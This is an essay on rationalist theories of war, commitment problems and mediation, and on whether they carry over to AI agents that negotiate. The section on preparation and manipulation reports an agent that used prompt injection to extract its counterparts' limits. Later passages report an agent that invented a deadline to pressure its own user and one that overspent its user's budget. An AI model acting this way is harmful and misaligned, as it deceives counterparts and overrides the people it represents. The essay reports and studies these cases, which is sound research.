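# Do methods for preventing conflict between people also work between AI systems?

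## Why parties fight when a deal would serve both

People have many ways of settling disputes without a destructive fight. They bring in mediators, sign contracts, let inspectors into each other's factories, publicly limit their own options, and keep phone lines open between governments that distrust each other. Since about the 1960s, economists and political scientists have also had at least the beginnings of a theory of why these methods help.

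An AI agent is a software system, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps with some latitude about how. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Agents with different principals can haggle over a price, compete for the same machines or, in the scenarios that worry some researchers most, help to run armed forces. They too can end up in conflict, meaning a costly outcome, such as a war, a carried-out threat or a collapsed deal, that every party would have given something to avoid. Whether methods that prevent conflict between people would help AI agents depends a good deal on what causes conflict, and on whether those causes have anything to do with being human.

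### The bargaining range

Wars happen even though everyone knows beforehand that they are destructive. The political scientist Fearon (1995) made this the central puzzle in *Rationalist Explanations for War*. He argues that an explanation of war has to show what kept the two sides from agreeing in advance on roughly the division that the war would have produced, which would have spared them the losses of fighting. In his view, showing that both sides had something to gain by a war doesn't explain why they fought.

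Suppose that two states, A and B, dispute a territory worth 100 to each of them. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and the fighting causes losses of 15 to A and 10 to B. On average, war leaves A with 60 − 15 = 45 and B with 40 − 10 = 30, for a total of 75, because the fighting destroys 25. Any peaceful split that gives A more than 45 and B more than 30 is better for both, so A's share can be anywhere between 45 and 70. This is the bargaining range. More generally, if A wins with probability p and the two sides' losses from fighting are a and b, the range runs from 100p − a to 100p + b. Its width is a + b, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

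Both sides in the example expect to gain from a war (45 and 30 are both more than zero), but each would gain more from peace. Expecting to gain is therefore not enough to explain a war, though many writers had thought it was.

Fearon's result depends on three assumptions. He assumes that there is some true probability that A would win, even if neither side knows it, that neither side likes gambling for its own sake, and that the two can divide the stakes finely enough for some split to fall inside the range. He considers none of these very demanding, and if he is right, a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting nearly always exists. He finds two main reasons why the parties still fail to reach one.

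### Private information

The first is private information, which is what one side knows about its own strength, its aims or the harm a war would do to it, and has reason to misstate. Suppose the example is the same, except that A does not know how much a war would harm B. With probability 1/4 the harm is 10, as before, and otherwise it is 30. B is "tough" in the first case and "soft" in the second. A makes one demand, and B accepts it or fights.

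The tough B can get 30 by fighting, so it will accept a demand of at most 70. The soft B would get only 40 − 30 = 10 from a war, so it will accept a demand of up to 90. (Strictly, A should ask for slightly less in each case, so that B prefers the deal to war.) A can demand 70 and be sure of getting it. If it demands 90, it has a three in four chance of facing the soft B and getting 90, and a one in four chance of facing the tough B and ending up in a war worth 45 to A. The average is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 45 = 78.75, which is more than 70, so A demands 90 and accepts a one in four chance of a war it would rather avoid.

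A made a reasonable choice given its beliefs, accepting a bigger risk for a bigger prize. If it thought the chance of facing the tough B was higher than 4 in 9, it would do better to play safe. A bargaining range exists in either case. Against the tough B it runs from 45 to 70, but A's demand is above 70.

A can't find out whether B is tough by asking, because the soft B would also claim to be tough. If A believed the claim, it would demand 70 instead of 90, and the soft B would keep 30 instead of 10. A can work this out too, so it learns nothing from the answer. Fearon proves a version of this for announcements that B can make without giving anything up. As long as A does not choose its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

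His main example is July 1914. The Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia, which was true. But German leaders knew that Russia would have reason to say this whether or not it was true, and the German foreign secretary had already written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

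A state can make its threats and promises more credible by mobilising troops, signing an alliance or staking its leaders' reputation at home. These actions signal resolve to the extent that a less resolved state would avoid them. But the actions that best meet this condition often create a real danger of war, so a state may have to risk war to show that it is willing to fight.

Private information about strength can prevent a deal in much the same way. If A puts its own chance of winning at 0.6 and B puts its own at 0.7, A wants at least 45 and B at least 60, which add up to more than the 100 available. Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had far better intelligence, put the odds at about even if Japan attacked at once. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate by talking, because the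 Russians had no reason to believe a boast, and explaining the war plan in detail would have ruined it.

Fearon himself points out a gap in the evidence for this second version. If hidden strength often mattered, leaders who met a stubborn opponent should sometimes have concluded that they were less likely to win than they had thought, but he knew of no clear instance in any international crisis. The version about resolve has better support, because leaders often revise their view of how *willing* the other side is to fight. Disagreements about strength may owe more to the difficulty of forecasting a war than to hidden information.

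### Commitment problems

In the next example, both sides know all the costs again (15 for A and 10 for B), but they can't divide the territory until next year. By then A will have rearmed, and its chance of winning will have risen from 0.6 to 0.9. War next year would be worth 90 − 15 = 75 to A, so B could get at most 25 from a deal. War today is worth 40 − 10 = 30 to B, so B attacks today.

The war leaves A worse off too. A gets 45 from it, and would gladly have promised B, say, 35 next year and kept 65. B would have accepted if it could have relied on the promise. But next year A will be able to get 75 by fighting, and nothing will hold it to 65, so B cannot rely on the promise even if A means it. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side would later gain by breaking it and cannot prove that it will not.

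Fearon points out that B fears the peace it would have to accept once A is strong, even if it does not expect A to attack next year. B's distrust does not come from doubt about A's character, since both sides understand each other perfectly.

Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) gives a general condition for this kind of breakdown. Bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains of the prize after each side has received as much as it could get by fighting. In the example, A's value for war rises from 45 to 75, a shift of 30, while the surplus is 100 − 45 − 30 = 25. If A's chance of winning rose only to 0.8, the shift would be 20, A could credibly leave B as much as 35, and peace would at least be possible. Powell's own version covers a stream of benefits over many periods, discounts later benefits and lets the rising side concede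 something immediately, but the condition has the same form.

The condition also covers cases other than slow rearmament, such as an advantage to striking first. Suppose A wins with probability 0.75 if it attacks first and 0.45 if B does. To leave B alone, A now needs at least 75 − 15 = 60, and B needs 55 − 10 = 45. No split of 100 satisfies both, although many splits would be better for both than a war. Powell treats this as another shift in power, because a side that keeps negotiating gives the other the chance to strike first. The same applies to concessions that make the side receiving them stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, in large part, Fearon suggests, because the Finns feared Stalin would use them to press for more.

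Powell thinks his colleagues had relied too heavily on private information to explain war. Seventy of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, and it is hard to believe that the two sides were still learning about each other at the end. He makes a similar point about 1939. Britain went to war after becoming more certain of what Hitler wanted, whereas in the standard informational models certainty leads to a settlement.

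The commitment account is also incomplete. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object in *The Armed Peace* that it does not specify how fighting resolves the commitment problem. The worked example assumes an answer, since the winner of the war keeps everything permanently. But many wars end in a negotiated settlement, with both sides still armed and the original promise no easier to believe.

Gartzke (1999) makes a broader complaint about both mechanisms in *War Is in the Error Term*. He argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war between rational states but not enough to explain any particular war, which then depends on something like a coin toss. The private-information example illustrates his point, because the outcome depends on which B happens to be there. Fearon grants much of this. States always have secrets and never have a world government to enforce their promises, so neither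 fact can explain by itself why one crisis ends in war and another does not. The theory identifies a few ways a good deal can fail, but not how often deals will fail.

### Indivisible stakes

Fearon doubts a third possible reason, which is that the parties may be unable to split the prize, as when only one prince can sit on a throne. If the only possible outcomes are "all to A" and "all to B", neither falls between 45 and 70. He replies that most disputes have many parts, that the side that gives way can take money or a concession on another issue, and that the parties can take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. When states find a stake impossible to divide, the obstacle is usually domestic politics.

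Powell treats this reason as another case of the previous one, the commitment problem. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, but one in which fighting causes losses. If A and B drew lots instead, with a 0.6 chance for A, A would expect 60 rather than 45 and B would expect 40 rather than 30. Both would prefer this deal to war, but the loser of the draw could still fight. If B lost, it would have nothing, and war would still be worth 30 to it, so A could not rely on B's promise to accept the result.

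### Limits of the model

All of this concerns parties that calculate well and act as one. From the start, Fearon sets aside leaders who misjudge what a war will bring and leaders who enjoy its benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, though he does not think these cases are rare.

The model has no obvious place for anger and honour either, though one can make them fit. If B would rather fight than be seen to give way, B may gain more from the act of fighting than it loses, and the bargaining range can shrink to nothing. People do behave like this over small sums. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. A refusal leaves both with nothing, yet people commonly refuse splits they find unfair.

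Leaders may choose war because they themselves gain from it. Powell sketches a state with two factions, in which a government that fights and wins is more likely to stay in office. That government may prefer a large share of a smaller total, and so choose war even when the country as a whole would do better to settle. An AI agent acting for a principal could raise a similar problem if it pursues something other than what the principal wants.

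### The prisoner's dilemma

A much simpler game isolates the commitment problem, and a lot of the research on AI agents uses it. Two states choose at the same time whether to disarm (cooperate) or build weapons (defect). The payoffs are as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A 2, B 2 | A 0, B 3 |
| A defects | A 3, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

A does better to defect whatever B does, getting 3 instead of 2 if B cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if B defects. The same is true for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could gain a point by defecting.

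The prisoner's dilemma is the standard example of a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all are better off if all cooperate than if none do. Both players know all the payoffs, and talking doesn't change them.

### How the question reached AI

Two documents from 2020 applied these ideas to AI. The first, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), came out in January from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes that advanced AI might bring. It set out a research agenda on catastrophic failures of cooperation between AI systems powerful enough to change the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Clifton started from Fearon's three explanations but dropped indivisible stakes for Powell's reason. In his version of the argument,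 two countries that both trust the same war simulator could simulate the war and abide by the result instead of fighting.

Clifton expected AI to change the problem in some respects, because AI systems might be able to make commitments that people cannot, alter themselves or build successors, and model one another closely. He allowed that some of this might not help, since a party that can commit to a fair settlement can also commit to carrying out a threat. AI systems may also lack some abilities that people have. A person's visible anger can make a threat believable because it is hard to fake, and AI systems have not evolved such a signal.

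Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, published the second document, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, in December 2020. It proposes cooperation as a field of AI research in its own right. It argues that machine learning has paid too much attention to games such as chess and Go, in which no deal is possible because one player's gain is the other's loss. By its rough count, 10 to 15 per cent of the citations that machine-learning papers made to multi-agent work went to games of pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent for economics papers. It too cites Fearon and Powell for the claim that rational parties fail to cooperate only because of problems of information or commitment. It uses the prisoner's dilemma to show why commitment problems need their own remedy. Better understanding would not help the players, but a binding promise to cooperate if and only if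 the other does would solve the dilemma.

Both agendas leave open how well a theory of rational states fits software. Dafoe and colleagues expect that machines may deal with each other very differently from the way people do, partly by following the principles of rational choice more closely. That would make Fearon's model a better description of AI agents than of the governments he wrote about. Clifton is less sure. A system whose training resembles evolution, or one with a person in the loop, might rely on a mix of rules of thumb, some of them human. This could well be true of an agent that learned to bargain from human writing, which might refuse an insulting offer as people do. Researchers also disagree about whether very capable systems would need any help to avoid conflict.

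### Three senses of transfer

To ask whether a method "transfers" from people to AI agents is to ask up to three different things, and the answers can differ.

This explanation of conflict may carry over to AI systems. Suppose two AI agents are bargaining over a software licence, where the seller's principal would accept as little as 60 and the buyer's would pay up to 80. The seller's agent guesses that the buyer can probably afford more, asks for 90 and refuses to come down, so the sale collapses. The seller's agent has taken the same gamble as A. The reasoning requires only payoffs, beliefs and choices, so it isn't specific to war. Fearon notes that it exactly parallels work on why people take lawsuits to a costly trial when they could settle.

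Commitment devices, which make a promise or threat believable by removing or penalising the option to go back on it, may also work between AI systems. For example, two traders who distrust each other can each leave a deposit with a third party, who gives a cheater's deposit to the other trader. Two AI agents can use the same arrangement, but only if there is money to forfeit and the prospect of forfeiting it changes what the agents do. A deposit would not solve the commitment problem for an agent that gives no weight to its principal's losses.

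The size of the effect may also carry over, but it may not. For example, a mediator might raise the number of disputes that settle from 50 in 100 to 70 when the parties are people, but only from 90 to 92 when they are AI agents. The mediator helps in both cases, but the gain with agents might not justify the fee. The bargaining model cannot be used to calculate these figures, and a trial on people would measure only the first pair. Measuring the effect on agents requires an experiment with agents.

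## Human negotiating advice given to AI agents

Business schools have taught negotiation for decades, and much of what they teach aims to stop a good deal from falling through. An AI agent that takes written instructions can receive the same advice as a student. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of such advice in a tournament where 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for language-model negotiators, which then bargained with each other 180,098 times. The tournament was based on one that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, in which experts submitted strategies for playing the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly.

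### Creating value and claiming it

The two states in Fearon's model divide a prize of fixed size. Haggling over the price of a chair is similar, but many negotiations cover several issues, some of which matter more to one side and some to the other. Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about the length of the lease and about parking. The landlord can gain up to 300 points on the lease and 100 on parking, while the tenant can gain up to 100 on the lease and 300 on parking. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 150 + 50 = 200 points. If the landlord gets the lease length it wants and the tenant gets the parking, each gets 300.

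Negotiation researchers call this kind of trade logrolling. It creates value, because the joint total rises from 400 to 600. Claiming value means getting a larger share of the total. The two aims can conflict, because the parties have to reveal what they care about to find the trade, and a landlord who admits to caring little about parking can't charge much for giving it up.

The human theory also covers a negotiator's warmth and dominance. Warmth means being friendly and sympathetic, and understanding the other side's needs without judging them. Dominance means firmly pressing one's own interests. Psychologists treat the two as independent, so a negotiator can be both warm and dominant, or neither. Warmth should help create value because people share more with someone they trust, though researchers disagree about whether it helps in plain haggling. Dominance should help a negotiator claim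 value, because ambitious opening demands and a show of resolve draw concessions.

Neither idea obviously applies to software. Courtesy might have no effect on a program without feelings, or a model that learned from human writing might respond to it much as people do.

### The tournament

The entrants practised on the sale of a used lamp, competed in a preliminary round, received feedback and then submitted a final prompt. Each exercise paired every prompt with every other prompt twice, once in each role.

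| Exercise | Prompts | Negotiations | Average share ending in a deal | Lowest and highest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of a used table (preliminary) | 254 | 64,262 | 75% | 9% to 96% |
| Price of a used chair | 197 | 38,612 | 68% | 40% to 86% |
| Employment contract | 197 | 38,612 | 69% | 44% to 84% |
| Rental contract | 197 | 38,612 | 63% | 39% to 87% |

The tournament's 451 agents all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model from 2024, so they differed only in their instructions. The organisers also told each agent to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to base all its behaviour on the entrant's advice. In pilot tests, this made the agents follow their prompts more closely.

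In the price exercises, an agent's value claimed was the gap between the agreed price and the price it could have got elsewhere, or zero if there was no deal. In the contract exercises, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and got 500 if the talks failed. Value created was the sum of both sides' points. Afterwards, the other agent filled in a questionnaire designed for people about the fairness of the talks, the relationship, and its satisfaction with the outcome and the process. The organisers also counted messages and treated fewer as better.

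To check models' answers to a satisfaction questionnaire, Vaccaro and colleagues had a model read transcripts of negotiations that involved real people and guess how those people had rated them. The guesses had a correlation of 0.576 with the true ratings over 228 cases. This is good evidence that a model can roughly predict how a person would feel about a negotiation, but it does not show that the model on the other side was pleased or offended.

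To measure style, the researchers had GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model, score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. One of them also scored a fifth of the prompts by hand, and those scores were fairly close to the model's.

### How warmth helped

Roughly 30% of negotiations ended without a deal. In the contract exercises, the average agent earned 1,634 points for employment and 1,900 for rental, compared with 500 for failing to reach a deal, so both sides would probably have preferred a deal in most of the negotiations that failed.

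When the researchers counted all the talks, including those that failed, agents with warm prompts earned more points in the contract exercises, claimed more in the price exercises, created more joint value and left the other agent more satisfied. Most of these associations were very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001), though the one for the price exercises was somewhat weaker (p = 0.012).

Among completed deals, however, agents with warm prompts earned fewer points than those with cold ones and no longer created significantly more value. Their overall advantage came from reaching agreement more often. In an invented example where each failed talk earns 500 points, a warm agent that closes 75 of 100 talks at an average of 2,100 points earns 1,700 per talk overall, while a cold agent that closes 60 at an average of 2,300 earns 1,580.

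This supports the human advice but not quite the human explanation. If warmth worked mainly by getting the parties to share information and find better trades, the deals themselves should have been better, and they weren't. Warmth seems mostly to have kept the talks from collapsing, which happens to be the part that bears on conflict. (The comparison of completed deals needs some care. An agent that closes more deals will also close some poor ones that a harder bargainer would have lost, and these pull its average down.)

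The transcripts fit this reading. Warm agents asked more questions, expressed thanks more often and used more positive language, and all three behaviors were associated with a higher chance of a deal. Longer conversations were more likely to end without a deal, though that may only be because negotiations that are going badly take longer.

### When dominance paid

A dominant agent takes much the same risk as state A in the private-information example, which demanded 90 and accepted some chance of war. The risk was worthwhile in the price exercises, where agents prompted to be dominant claimed more value even when every failed negotiation was counted as zero. When they reached a deal, they also got better terms in both kinds of exercise. Vaccaro and colleagues report that dominance made impasses more likely, but also that it had no significant effects on anything except value claiming, so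 the evidence that dominance causes impasses looks weaker than the evidence that warmth helps.

The extreme cases are easier to interpret. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the press release for the published version of the study, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents kept walking away, so it claimed little value. An agent called "Therapist 2.0", prompted to build rapport above all and then use everything it learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal, did well on all the main measures.

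Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side will keep negotiating however the other behaves.

### What a contest between prompts can test

In the tournament, advice written by people changed the results when one small model bargained with copies of itself. Deal rates in the final round ranged from about 40 to about 87 per cent depending on the prompt, which is a very large spread for instructions alone to produce. It is harder to say how much of that spread is due to warmth. With this many negotiations, the effect of warmth could be statistically significant but small. Nobody assigned warmth at random, and people who write warm prompts may also write better prompts in other ways.

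Many entrants drew the opposite lesson from their own results. After seeing how their first prompts had done, the 157 who took part in both rounds submitted second prompts that were, on average, colder and more dominant.

No people bargained in the tournament, so it can't show whether warmth matters as much to AI agents as to people. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares the two more directly. In that study, 216 people and several leading language models played the same bargaining games and made similar total gains with different trading strategies. Programs built to calculate probabilities gained more than either group, even though other players often rejected their aggressive proposals, so rejection evidently did them little harm in those games. The similar totals for people and models are therefore weak evidence that the same advice would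 help both.

The use of a small model is another reason to be careful about the size of the effect. In *PieArena* (2026), the much stronger GPT-5 matched or outperformed business-school students who had just taken a semester of negotiation classes and been coached for the task. Adding a software scaffold based on joint intentions helped the weaker models a lot but the strongest ones little. Instructions to be warm are a different kind of help, but they may also do less for a model that already bargains well.

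Vaccaro and colleagues present their result as support for Axelrod's finding that "nice" strategies did best. I think the two results concern rather different properties.

In Axelrod's contest, a "nice" strategy was one that never defected first. Warmth here describes an agent's tone, and an agent can be charming while planning to take everything. Axelrod's players also met the same opponent many times, while each of these negotiations was independent of the others.

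The stakes were also low. An agent that failed to reach a deal fell back on another furniture seller or on 500 points, and nobody could threaten it with anything worse. Agents could not break a deal once they had made it, so the commitment problem never arose. The results are relevant to breakdowns caused by private information and hard bargaining, where a breakdown harms no one.

### Preparation and manipulation

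Some of the most successful prompts used methods that depend on the negotiator being a language model. The prompt that earned the most points in the contract exercises instructed its agent to reason at length before bargaining and to hide that reasoning from the other side. The agent had to list its goals, weigh each issue, decide when it would walk away, guess the other side's priorities and compare strategies. This agent also ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and second of all agents for the other side's satisfaction. MIT Sloan reports that the overall winner, "NegoMate", used the same approach.

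This preparation comes straight from human textbooks, but people can't easily do all of it before each of nearly 400 negotiations. Many newer models reason before they answer without being told to, so the advantage it gives over other agents may not last.

The second method has no close human equivalent. A language model receives both its instructions and the other party's messages as text, and can mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text that the model treats as an instruction. An agent called "Inject+Voss" used it to make its counterparts reveal their bargaining limits, then questioned any offer worse than those limits. It was among the best at claiming value but ranked in the bottom 12 per cent for the other side's satisfaction, which lowered its overall score.

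State A could not find out whether B was tough by asking, but a trick like this would make B reveal it. A would then ask a tough B for less and avoid the war, while still taking as much as it could from a soft B. Manipulation could in principle prevent some negotiations from breaking down while leaving the victim with almost nothing. Vaccaro and colleagues did not compare such tactics systematically, so a few successful prompts can't show how often they work, especially against models with better defences.

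### Agents bargaining for real people

Much of the research on agents in markets uses invented buyers and goods. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market with synthetic customers and businesses. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Anthropic had its Claude model interview 69 employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and gave each of them $100 to spend. Their agents then bargained on the office messaging system without consulting them. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the goods themselves, so the project did not test whether agents keep the deals they make.

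Besides the real run of the market, Anthropic ran three other versions for comparison. In two of the four runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of the much stronger Claude Opus 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals each, a large difference given that the average person in the real run took part in between five and six. For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so having the weaker model cost a person roughly an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

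The people with the weaker model mostly didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals almost the same as the others did (4.06 against 4.05 on a seven-point scale where 4 is fair). Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, which is close to what chance would produce.

Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or at what price, after Anthropic controlled for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. In the tournament, by contrast, negotiating style affected results considerably. But the Anthropic study had only 69 volunteers, trading with colleagues, which is too few to rule out a moderate effect, and their agents had no instruction to disregard prior knowledge of negotiation. Anthropic calls the study a pilot with a self-selected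 group, in a market that it did not make especially competitive.

In simulations, the stronger model tends to win, but the size of its advantage varies between studies. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found large gaps between models in consumer bargaining. Larger models of the same family got better prices, and the seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* found that buyers with a weaker agent lost around 2 per cent in retail price negotiations, far less than in Anthropic's market.

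An agent can also reach a deal that the person it represents would have refused, and a count of completed deals would still record it as a success. Stanford HAI describes a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent bought one for $900 because the usual price was $1,000. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), a study of agents negotiating with their users present, describes an agent that invented a two-minute deadline and threatened to finalise the deal unless its user objected in time.

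## Mediators for people and for machines

When talks collapsed in Vaccaro and colleagues' tournament, there was no third party to help. People whose talks stall often turn to one. A facilitating mediator helps the two sides talk and may propose terms, but decides nothing. (This differs from the delegated mediator in game theory, which makes moves on the players' behalf.) Third parties mediated at some point in 30 per cent of the international crises between 1918 and 1996, according to a count that the political scientists Fey and Ramsay cite.

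### The parts of the job

A mediator may begin by calming people down, since anger tends to provoke more anger until neither side will compromise. She may pass information between them, such as a warning that the other side really will fight. She may also look for trades like the one between the landlord and the tenant, which is easier when both sides can tell her in confidence what they care about.

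Beardsley (2013), in *Using the Right Tool for the Job*, describes two more jobs for mediators, which often require leverage (the power to reward or punish). A mediator can shield leaders from a backlash at home when they make an unpopular concession. A mediator can also guarantee the agreement, so that a side that disarms doesn't have to rely on its enemy's word.

These jobs address different causes of conflict. Carrying information between the sides helps when the cause is private information, and a guarantee helps when it is a commitment problem. A good trade enlarges the prize, which leaves more room for a deal. Fearon's model leaves out anger and leaders' fear for their own position, among other things.

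### Why a neutral mediator may not be believed

In 1982, after Argentina had seized the Falkland Islands, the American secretary of state Alexander Haig sent an envoy to warn General Galtieri that Britain would fight. The warning was true, but Galtieri did not believe it and replied, "Why are you telling me this? The British won't fight." In 1999, after NATO had bombed Serbia for months, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. The Russians told Slobodan Milosevic to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

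*Which Side Are You On?* (Kydd, 2003) attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Haig admitted that his were with Britain, so he would have given the same warning whether or not it was true. Russia leaned towards Serbia and did not want to frighten it into a needless concession. Kydd also makes the more surprising argument that a mediator with no preference between the sides has much the same problem as Haig.

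The earlier example of A and B shows why. A does not know whether B is tough (a 25 per cent chance) or soft, so it demands 90 and accepts a 25 per cent chance of war. Suppose a mediator has studied B and judges it correctly nine times in ten. If she reported honestly and A believed her, A would demand 70 on hearing "tough" and 90 on hearing "soft". War would then break out only when she mistook a tough B for a soft one, or 2.5 per cent of the time.

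But suppose the mediator cares only about avoiding war, and has concluded that B is soft, with about a 1 in 28 chance of being wrong. If she says "soft", A demands 90 and that chance of war remains, whereas if she says "tough", A demands 70 and there is no risk of war. So she says "tough" whatever she believes. A can work this out, so it ignores her and demands 90, and the chance of war goes back to 1 in 4.

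A mediator who shares A's interests does better. When she thinks B is soft, a demand of 90 is worth about 88 to A on average, compared with a safe 70, so she says "soft". When she thinks B is tough, the same demand is worth only about 56, so she says "tough". She has no reason to lie in either case, so A can believe her.

In Kydd's full model, B's losses from war can take any value in a range, and the mediator must favour A enough, but not too much. A mediator who favoured A too strongly would hide B's toughness to stop A from conceding anything. Kydd's formulas also imply, importantly for machines, that the bias a mediator needs shrinks towards zero as her information becomes more reliable. In the example, a mediator who was never wrong about B would risk nothing by saying "soft".

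The mediator can't rely on B for this information, because B has as much reason to bluff to her as to A. She needs other sources, such as an intelligence service. Beardsley, citing Fey and Ramsay, notes that third parties often struggle to learn anything the disputants don't already know. Kydd adds that the people best placed to know what one side is thinking tend to sympathise with it, as Haig did after long dealings with British officials.

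The historical support for the theory is suggestive. Kydd cites a study by Regan in which conflicts with neutral interventions lasted longer than those with biased ones. In another study he cites, by Gelpi, states that challenged the status quo did worse in a crisis when their own ally mediated. But many of Gelpi's mediators were great powers that could bribe or threaten an ally, and Kydd grants that this is a different mechanism. Another scholar, Stigler, disputes even the Kosovo case, doubting both that Russia still sided with Milosevic and that the threat of invasion mattered.

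### How long mediated peace lasts

Leverage can produce an agreement quickly. Beardsley, Biswas and colleagues (2006), in *Mediation Style and Crisis Outcomes*, compared mediators who mainly helped the parties communicate, those who drafted proposals, and those who used rewards and threats. Mediators who used rewards and threats did the most to bring about formal agreements and end crises, but those who mainly helped the parties communicate did the most to reduce tension afterwards.

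*Agreement without peace?* (Beardsley, 2008) examined the longer-term effects of mediation in international crises from 1918 to 2001. Mediation helped the parties settle, but the agreement could be less durable than one they would have reached alone. As Pospieszna and Schneider (2011) summarise his results, mediation made renewed conflict less likely for the first few years but more likely in the long run. They also cite an earlier study by Werner that found no effect on how long peace lasted.

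His reason is that a mediator creates artificial incentives, which fade. In the first example of A and B, war was worth 45 to A. Suppose a mediator persuades A to accept a share of 40 by adding payments worth 10. When the payments stop, A has only 40 and would do better to fight.

Rwanda is Beardsley's starkest case. Outside powers pushed the parties into the Arusha Accords of 1993 and promised peacekeepers to guarantee them. The force arrived slowly and was weaker than expected, and Hutu extremists left out of the deal used the opening to prepare for genocide. In Aceh, by contrast, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari could not reward or punish anyone, and he helped produce a settlement that turned a rebel group into a political party. The tsunami of 2004 and the Indonesian army's gains had already given both sides reasons to settle. Beardsley doesn't conclude that leverage is always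 a mistake. In Bosnia, NATO bombing and Richard Holbrooke's pressure stopped the killing after gentler efforts had failed, though the peace remained fragile.

Comparing mediated and unmediated wars can mislead, because mediators do not choose their cases at random. Gartner and Bercovitch, in *Overcoming obstacles to peace*, argue that mediated settlements look fragile largely because mediators get the hard disputes, whose settlements would be short-lived anyway, and that mediation itself makes a settlement last longer. Researchers can run cleaner tests on smaller disputes. Fanning, an economist, cites a controlled study of custody disputes in which mediation halved the time parents took to agree and left them more satisfied. But custody agreements have a court to enforce them, which peace settlements usually lack.

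### An AI mediator in a quarrel over a jersey

Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, compared an AI mediator with novice human mediators and with no mediator. In their scenario, a buyer orders a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believes the wrong one arrived and demands a refund. The seller replies that the buyer misread the listing. Each has posted a bad review of the other. They have to settle the refund (full, partial or none), what happens to each review, and who apologises.

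The researchers recruited 164 people online to play the seller. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, always played the buyer, because the researchers wanted disputes that needed a mediator. In earlier disputes between people, the talks usually collapsed when a seller answered an angry buyer with anger, but many human buyers stayed calm. Of the sellers, 59 had no mediator, 50 had another online worker as mediator and 55 had an AI. For the AI mediator, the small model GPT-5 mini rated the need to step in from one to ten after each message, and if the score was above seven, the larger GPT-5 wrote a message. The human and AI mediators had almost the same instructions, and both could see how much each side valued each issue.

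Each seller divided 100 points among the four issues, and earned a bonus for getting what he or she had called important. To measure how much room there was for a trade, Hale and Gratch defined a dispute's integrative potential (IP) as

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖)

where b and s are the buyer's and the seller's lists of points. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists, which equals 1 when both sides rank the issues in the same proportions and leaves an IP of zero. The buyer always put 57 points on the refund, 14 on keeping its own review, 16 on removing the seller's and 13 on an apology. A seller with average preferences put about 39, 30, 16 and 15 points on the same issues, which gives an IP of only 0.08. If a seller put 70 points on getting rid of the buyer's review and 10 on everything else, the IP would be 0.59, and the obvious deal would be a refund in exchange for the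 review.

The clearest result is that the seller's messages showed less negative emotion just after the AI mediator intervened than just before. GPT-4.1 scored every message for anger, fear and sadness, and negative emotion fell from 0.24 to 0.18 on a scale from zero to one (t = 3.20, p < .01). It did not fall significantly with the human mediators, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI would have stepped in. The difference between the three conditions was significant (F(2, 154) = 4.57, p = .01). Positive emotion rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI mediator, but the difference between conditions was not significant (p = .11).

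This measure has a weakness. When people rated a sample of the same messages, their ratings agreed moderately well with the model's for anger (r = .58) but hardly at all for sadness (.10) and fear (.03). When the researchers tested the three emotions separately, no difference between conditions was statistically significant, although anger and fear came close (p = .07 for both).

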